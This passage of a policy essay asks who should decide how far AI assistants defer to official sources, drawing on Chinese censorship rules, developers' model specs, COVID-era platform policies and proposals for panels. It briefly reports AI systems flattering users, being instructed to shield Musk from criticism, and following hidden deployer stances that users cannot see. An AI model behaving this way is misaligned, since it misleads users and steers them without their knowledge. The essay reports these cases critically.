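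The wording on truth softened much as GSA's did. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate. After companies objected that no language model could guarantee this, the final version called for effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, but it kept the political prohibitions.

Technical requirements published in February 2024 set numerical standards for those prohibitions. A developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and show that the model refuses at least 95% of them. It must also keep another 500 that the model should answer, of which the model may refuse no more than 5%. The second set has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by having its model refuse all political questions. The developer must train the model to recognize which sensitive questions it should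 answer and to give acceptable answers to them.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with under 3% for OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. The Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones when questioned in English, which suggests that developers' choices contributed, along with censored training text. In September 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre ran copies of the models on its own computers, so filters on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the result.

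The centre is part of a rival government. It had instructions under the Action Plan to look for Chinese propaganda, but no matching instruction to test American models for deference to Washington. Both audits also focused on politics, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese models handle climate science or vaccine safety.

The American rules are far milder because they apply to federal purchases, a company can decline the contract, and courts can review what agencies do. In China, state authorities decide what is false, a question the American documents leave open. The risk of this became clear in January 2020, when police in Wuhan reprimanded the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang for spreading untrue statements about a new SARS-like illness. An assistant bound by the official judgment would have told people in Wuhan that his warning was a rumour until police withdrew the reprimand in March, six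 weeks after he had died of COVID-19.

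## Who should decide how far a model defers

Even if nobody trains a model to trust the CDC, its training text and its graders' preferences will lead it to favour some sources over others, so a developer cannot avoid influencing how far it defers. China's government has claimed the power to decide how far models should defer. American law does not assign that decision to anyone, so developers make it by default. But governments, the organisations that deploy models, users, scientific bodies and panels of citizens all have some claim to make it or share in it.

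Deciding how far a model should defer to an agency involves factual questions, such as how often the agency's statements about vaccines turn out to be wrong, and value judgments, such as whether it is worse for an assistant to repeat a false warning or to withhold a true one. Few of the people or institutions that could make this decision are well placed to judge both.

### Elected governments

The argument for elected governments rests on democratic accountability:

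1. How far assistants trust official sources affects the health and knowledge of millions of people.
2. Decisions with such wide effects should rest with people whom the public can remove.
3. Voters can remove a government, but not the managers of an AI company.

An elected government should therefore make the decision, just as it decides which vaccines schools require and how much pollution a factory may emit.

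However, voters need to know how a government is doing to hold it to account, and they learn this partly from official assessments. An administration that decides how far assistants defer to its own statements about vaccines also influences the information that voters use to judge its vaccine policy. The argument also doesn't apply to people abroad. A parent in Denmark may ask an American assistant about autism but cannot vote against the president who appointed the American health secretary.

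A defender of this view can reply that legislatures often set procedures without choosing results. Many countries, for example, have laws that keep ministers from influencing the figures their statistics offices publish. Congress could require developers to disclose which sources their models defer to, and could ban secret requests from officials. Such rules would address much of the worry about self-serving governments, but they would leave the choice of sources to someone else. They would also need enforcers, and the federal purchasing rules show that even requiring models to be truthful can give an agency's appointees a say in whether a model may contradict them.

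### Developers

Only a developer can see all of a model's training text, guidelines and instructions, and it can correct some mistakes within hours. A company that selects sources for its readers also has some claim to editorial freedom. If the decision should go to whoever can carry it out, and the state should not override editorial choices, then developers should decide. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court similarly reasoned that a state may not interfere with a social media platform's selection of posts merely to improve the balance of public debate.

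The comparison with an editor weakens as fewer companies serve more people. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging the evidence on some vaccine. If one assistant serves everybody, there is a 10% chance that everybody gets the wrong answer. If ten equally popular assistants have developers who judge the evidence independently, the average user's risk is still 10%, but the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. Journalists and users could also notice that the assistants disagree. Real assistants are much less independent, because they learn from much of the same text.

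Developers can answer that they publish their rules, so anyone can object to them. The strength of this answer depends on what the rules contain and whether the models follow them.

### What developers' documents say about authority and consensus

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. An agency reversing itself without new evidence is a good example. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how the company divides authority: OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications, and users direct the model within both sets of limits.

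*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new rulebook with an older one and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives more detail on settled questions. If there is no "valid opposing perspective", the model should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". It may explain that a theory has no factual support, but should not try to persuade the user. Before a model can apply this rule to autism, someone has to decide whether the CDC's rewritten page counts as a valid opposing perspective.

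The same version gives retrieved web pages no authority by default. This protects users from commands hidden in those pages, because the model has no obligation to follow them. The rule does not settle how far the model should believe a page's claims.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI made a more specific promise never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. That would rule out an instruction like the one that had Grok ignore sources critical of Elon Musk. The promise does not cover assistants that other businesses build with OpenAI's models.

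Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. During training, Claude uses the document to criticise and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026). Under the constitution, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should be factually accurate on every topic and try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

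Anthropic checks for political bias with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints. An automated grader, itself a Claude model, scores the replies partly on whether both offer similarly strong evidence. This method, like the Energy Department's prompt-pair tests, works badly when one side has much better evidence than the other.

The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports a critique from outside Anthropic. Shany and his co-authors welcome the constitution's release but find it unclear which sources its guidelines draw on. They also ask how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers who examine the company critically.

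Google's guidelines for its Gemini app have ruled out medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus and could cause serious harm. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic thus direct their models to follow evidence or consensus rather than a named agency, which leads to the right answer on autism. But someone has to determine what the consensus is, and in practice that is the company's staff, the people who grade training examples, and the model itself.

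xAI has addressed official authority more bluntly. Techyes quotes a published Grok prompt that calls the chatbot "extremely skeptical" and tells it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". For contentious topics, Grok 4's prompt in July 2025 asked for sources representing "all parties and stakeholders", according to The Decoder. Scepticism would help Grok with the CDC's autism page, but might also lead it to doubt an accurate hurricane forecast. A search for all stakeholders would give an anti-vaccine campaign group a place beside the researchers.

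After users caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions, xAI acknowledged that this was wrong for a "truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model, The Decoder (2025) reported. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists a tendency to deceive users among the behaviours the company evaluates, but an assistant without that tendency can still repeat false claims from an official page.

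Published rules also help only if the models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) notes "significant gaps" in compliance, including an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI's rules forbade. To measure compliance, OpenAI has had GPT-5 Thinking score each answer five times against the rules and taken the median. An AI grader can check far more answers than people could, but if it relies on the same sources as the model it is grading, it will miss the mistakes both models make.

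Publishing a model's instructions has led to a correction at least once. Users spotted Grok's instruction protecting Musk and Trump because xAI had made its prompts public, and the company removed the instruction immediately. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should" (Fortune, 2025). But outsiders can only object to such a rule, and the company decides whether to change it. At OpenAI, staff from research, safety, legal, communications and global affairs contribute to the Model Spec. Involving several departments probably limits any one executive's influence, but everyone involved works for a company that wants good relations with governments.

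### Platforms that tied their COVID-19 rules to health authorities

A developer that doubts its own expertise could follow the health authorities. Social media companies tried this during the pandemic. In May 2020 YouTube banned videos that contradicted medical information from the WHO or local health authorities. It had good reasons, since it had to deal with huge numbers of videos quickly, and some recommended dangerous treatments.

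In April 2021 YouTube removed a video of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, discussing the pandemic with several scientists, some of whom argued that children did not need masks. YouTube said this contradicted the consensus of health authorities. But the CDC recommended masks from the age of two, while the WHO advised against requiring them for children aged five or under. One of the scientists, Jay Bhattacharya, became director of the National Institutes of Health in 2025. A rule that equates truth with the official position could make his once-forbidden views authoritative without any new study.

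The companies later dropped most of these policies, including Facebook's ban on claims that the virus was man-made. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rules in November 2022, soon after Musk bought it. In April 2023 the Oversight Board, an outside panel Meta created to review its decisions, advised the company to reassess each of the roughly 80 claims it was removing. Meta ended the rules in the United States and many other countries that June, and YouTube retired its last separate COVID-19 policies in December 2024. The end of the emergency and a changed political climate both contributed, so these reversals do not show that most of the removed posts were right.

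An assistant has an easier task than a platform because it can report that authorities disagree, while a platform must either keep a post or remove it. But requiring an assistant to follow officials strictly still fails when they contradict each other. After November 2025, a rule against contradicting either the CDC or the WHO would have barred an assistant from denying or suggesting a link between vaccines and autism.

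### Organisations that deploy a model

The organisation that deploys an assistant to the public usually knows who will use it and why. It may also have to answer to a court or a licensing board for bad advice. If control should go to whoever knows the purpose and bears the responsibility, the deployer should decide how far the assistant defers. A children's hospital could have its assistant follow the pediatricians' vaccine schedule, and a county health department could have its assistant follow county guidance.

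OpenAI largely accepts this argument. It gives businesses broad latitude because it believes that those that restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Anthropic also lets business customers configure Claude to reflect their own values and perspectives.

But competition only protects users who can notice a restriction and leave. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks whether the model believes in affirmative action gets a firm no, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Someone who has to use an employer's health-plan assistant could not easily leave even if they noticed a restriction. When the deployer is a government, as with America.gov, relying on competition leaves the decision with the government.

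Disclosure would solve part of the problem. A hospital could state beside the chat box that its assistant follows the American Academy of Pediatrics' guidance, and parents could then seek a second opinion. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid some forms of intentional deception. But a notice helps people much less if they have no other assistant to turn to.

### Users

Adults choose their own doctors and newspapers. If people are entitled to decide whom to believe, and an assistant is their tool, they should decide how far it defers. OpenAI's October 2026 rules support this up to a point. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from them saying that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants.

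Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a model uses its own judgment on a person's behalf. They created profiles of 100 imaginary Americans and had four models vote in their place on policy proposals. As a *delegate*, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a *trustee*, it estimated how much the person would gain or lose from each option over time and chose the better one.

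When the trustee gave most weight to long-term interests, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, in line with expert opinion. But support for increasing immigration also rose, from 59% to 92%, though there is no expert consensus on it. On such contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee.

On the subjects with an expert consensus, the models' default views already agreed with the experts, so the experiment cannot show whether the trustee was following expert opinion or its own. Either way, letting a model decide what is good for its users moves its answers towards views it acquired in training.

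That is a reason to leave more of the decision to users, but their choices also affect other people. A parent who picks an assistant that casts doubt on vaccines is also choosing for a child, and perhaps for classmates who cannot be vaccinated for medical reasons. Most people also never change their software settings, so whoever picks the default would still decide for them.

A supporter of user choice can answer that parents already make such decisions and that a setting doesn't have to change the facts. An assistant could show a user only the CDC's statements, with attribution and without endorsing them. OpenAI goes further by letting users change the model's factual stance through explicit instruction, though it wants the factual content of an answer to stay the same however a user phrases a question.

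### Independent scientific bodies

Weighing studies takes expertise that politicians and company managers mostly lack. If the decision depends on how well the evidence supports official claims, and independent scientists are the best judges of that, they should make it. Since 2025 several groups have taken on work that federal agencies used to do:

- *Medical societies.* In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months, although the CDC had stopped recommending them for healthy children. Maureen Durkin of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told The Transmitter that health insurers increasingly follow such recommendations when they decide which vaccines to cover.
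- *State alliances.* California, Oregon and Washington formed a group in September 2025 to issue joint vaccine advice. Hawaii joined them, and several northeastern states set up a similar group.
- *Climate and nature researchers.* The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society started a special collection of research on climate change in the United States. Authors of the cancelled National Nature Assessment founded an organisation called United by Nature to finish their report, as Harvey (2025), in *Trump uprooted a major climate effort. Scientists are fighting back*, describes.

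The climate work has a precedent. When the second National Climate Assessment was years late, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Ecological Society of America led a series of reports on regions such as California and the Great Lakes. But Katharine Hayhoe, who helped write several federal assessments, told Harvey that a special journal issue cannot replace one. The federal version had an exhaustive and expensive review by the National Academies, as well as translations, graphics and public outreach. Federal agencies also probably would not use a private version in their decisions.

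The public seems to trust at least one private body more than the CDC. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,006 American adults on 21–24 November 2025, just after the CDC changed its autism page. The center asked whose recommendation they would accept if the CDC and the American Medical Association, a national doctors' organisation, disagreed about a vaccine's safety.

| Group | AMA | CDC | Neither |
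|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 35% | 16% | 21% |
| Democrats | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| Independents and others | 31% | 18% | 23% |
| Republicans | 31% | 13% | 32% |

The remaining 27% of respondents were unsure. Ken Winneg, who manages the centre's survey research, said that most people in each party would accept the AMA's recommendation over the CDC's. That is true only if one excludes respondents who chose neither body or were unsure. People aged 65 or over preferred the AMA by 50% to 13%, while those under 30 were about equally likely to choose either body.

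If a developer replaced the CDC with the AMA as its default source on vaccines, more people would therefore approve than object, but nearly half would trust neither or not know which to trust. The survey is evidence that people would listen to the AMA, but it didn't measure accuracy, so an assistant still needs other evidence that the AMA is right.

These bodies can also be captured by industry or government. Vaccine manufacturers are among the pediatric academy's corporate donors, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. pointed out when the academy published its vaccine schedule. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the donations alone do not prove capture. The academy's position on autism matches the results of studies in several countries, so there is no sign that the money changed it. The academy also depends on government money. In December 2025 Kennedy's department cancelled several of the academy's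 grants, and in January 2026 a federal judge ordered the department to restore them while the academy pursued a claim of retaliation.

Officials can sometimes influence a private body without using money. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health removed age limits from its guidelines after Rachel Levine's office raised concerns about legislation. State alliances are even more exposed to political pressure because they answer to governors.

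Scientists can reply that outsiders can check a society's work and need not rely on its name. Eric Fombonne, an autism researcher at Oregon Health & Science University, told The Transmitter that he would trust a CDC finding only if the agency specified its analyses in advance and released all the data and code. An assistant could apply the same test to the pediatric academy and the AMA. Few organisations would pass it for every recommendation, but it would at least favour those that let others check their work.

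### Panels of citizens

Scientists have no special authority over values, and values affect how far an assistant should defer. Suppose an agency warns that a new vaccine may cause a rare heart problem, and the probability that the warning is correct is p. Repeating a false warning does harm C, because some people will skip a useful vaccine. Withholding a true one does harm L. Repeating the warning does less expected harm if

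p > C / (C + L)

If withholding a true warning is nine times as bad as repeating a false one, the assistant should repeat any warning with more than a 10% chance of being correct. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If repeating a false warning is three times as bad as withholding a true one, as it might be during a measles outbreak, the threshold is 75%.

Scientists can estimate p and the number of people each mistake would affect. But an epidemiologist's view on how to compare those people's losses counts for no more than anyone else's. If the people affected should decide how to compare the losses, and a randomly chosen panel represents them better than a company's staff does, then a panel should set the threshold.

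Developers have some experience of asking the public. Anthropic (2023) invited people to propose rules for an AI model and vote on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person, and Anthropic condensed the results into 75 principles for training a model. Consensus was high on most statements, although the participants fell into two opinion groups.

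One of the principles was that answers should be honest, reliable and "close to the truth". Almost nobody would disagree, but this does not help a model choose between the CDC and the pediatric academy. Citizens may lack the knowledge to make that choice, and whoever selects their briefing papers and expert witnesses could steer them.

Juries face the same difficulties and cope partly because both sides present evidence and the jurors answer a narrow question. A panel could work similarly if it set the ratio of harms and left scientists to estimate the probability. Random selection would make the panel's members hard to influence in advance, though it would not protect them from a slanted briefing.

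### Dividing the decision

Since each candidate is suited to only part of the decision, a developer could publish its rule for deferring to official sources, an outside science panel could rule on disputed cases, and users could have a right to see when major bodies disagree. The table shows how far each measure alone addresses the main objections.

| Objection | Developer's published rule | Outside science panel | Right to see the disagreement |
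|---|---|---|---|
| The public cannot remove the people who decide | Partly, since outsiders can criticise the rule | No, unless the public has a say in appointments | Partly, since users can reach their own conclusions |
| The people who decide lack expertise | No | Yes | No |
| The state interferes with a company's expression | Yes, if publication is voluntary | Yes, if the company joins voluntarily | Only if no law requires it |
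| One mistake reaches everybody | No | No, and sharing one panel makes it worse | Partly, since users also see other views |
| An interested party captures the decision | Partly, if the model follows the rule | Partly, but appointments become the target | Partly, since other bodies' views stay visible |

A published rule, an automatic check and a review panel could together have handled the CDC's autism page fairly well. Suppose a developer had published a rule that its model follows official text by default, but not when the text contradicts a large body of public evidence. An automatic check would have found the contradiction on 20 November 2025, and the model could have told parents about it that day. The panel could then have reviewed the page within a few weeks and published its reasons, including any dissent.

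The warning about a heart problem would still reach users on the first evening. A panel that had to approve every statement in advance would be too slow to allow that.

To avoid false balance, an assistant that shows users the disagreement also needs to show them what evidence each body relies on. A law requiring this would dictate part of what a company tells its users. American courts have accepted requirements to disclose plain facts more readily than other compelled speech, so requiring a link to each body's statement would probably be legally safer than prescribing wording.

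The panel's independence would depend on who appoints its members, who pays them and who chooses its cases. Meta's Oversight Board shows why the choice of cases matters. The board can overrule the company on individual posts, but Meta only has to consider its advice on policy. Meta did not ask for advice on its COVID-19 rules until July 2022, more than two years into the pandemic. A science panel should therefore be able to open a review without a developer's permission. If several developers shared its costs, no single company could threaten its budget. Members who rely on federal research grants would still be open to the kind of pressure the pediatric academy faced, which is a good reason to recruit some members from other countries.
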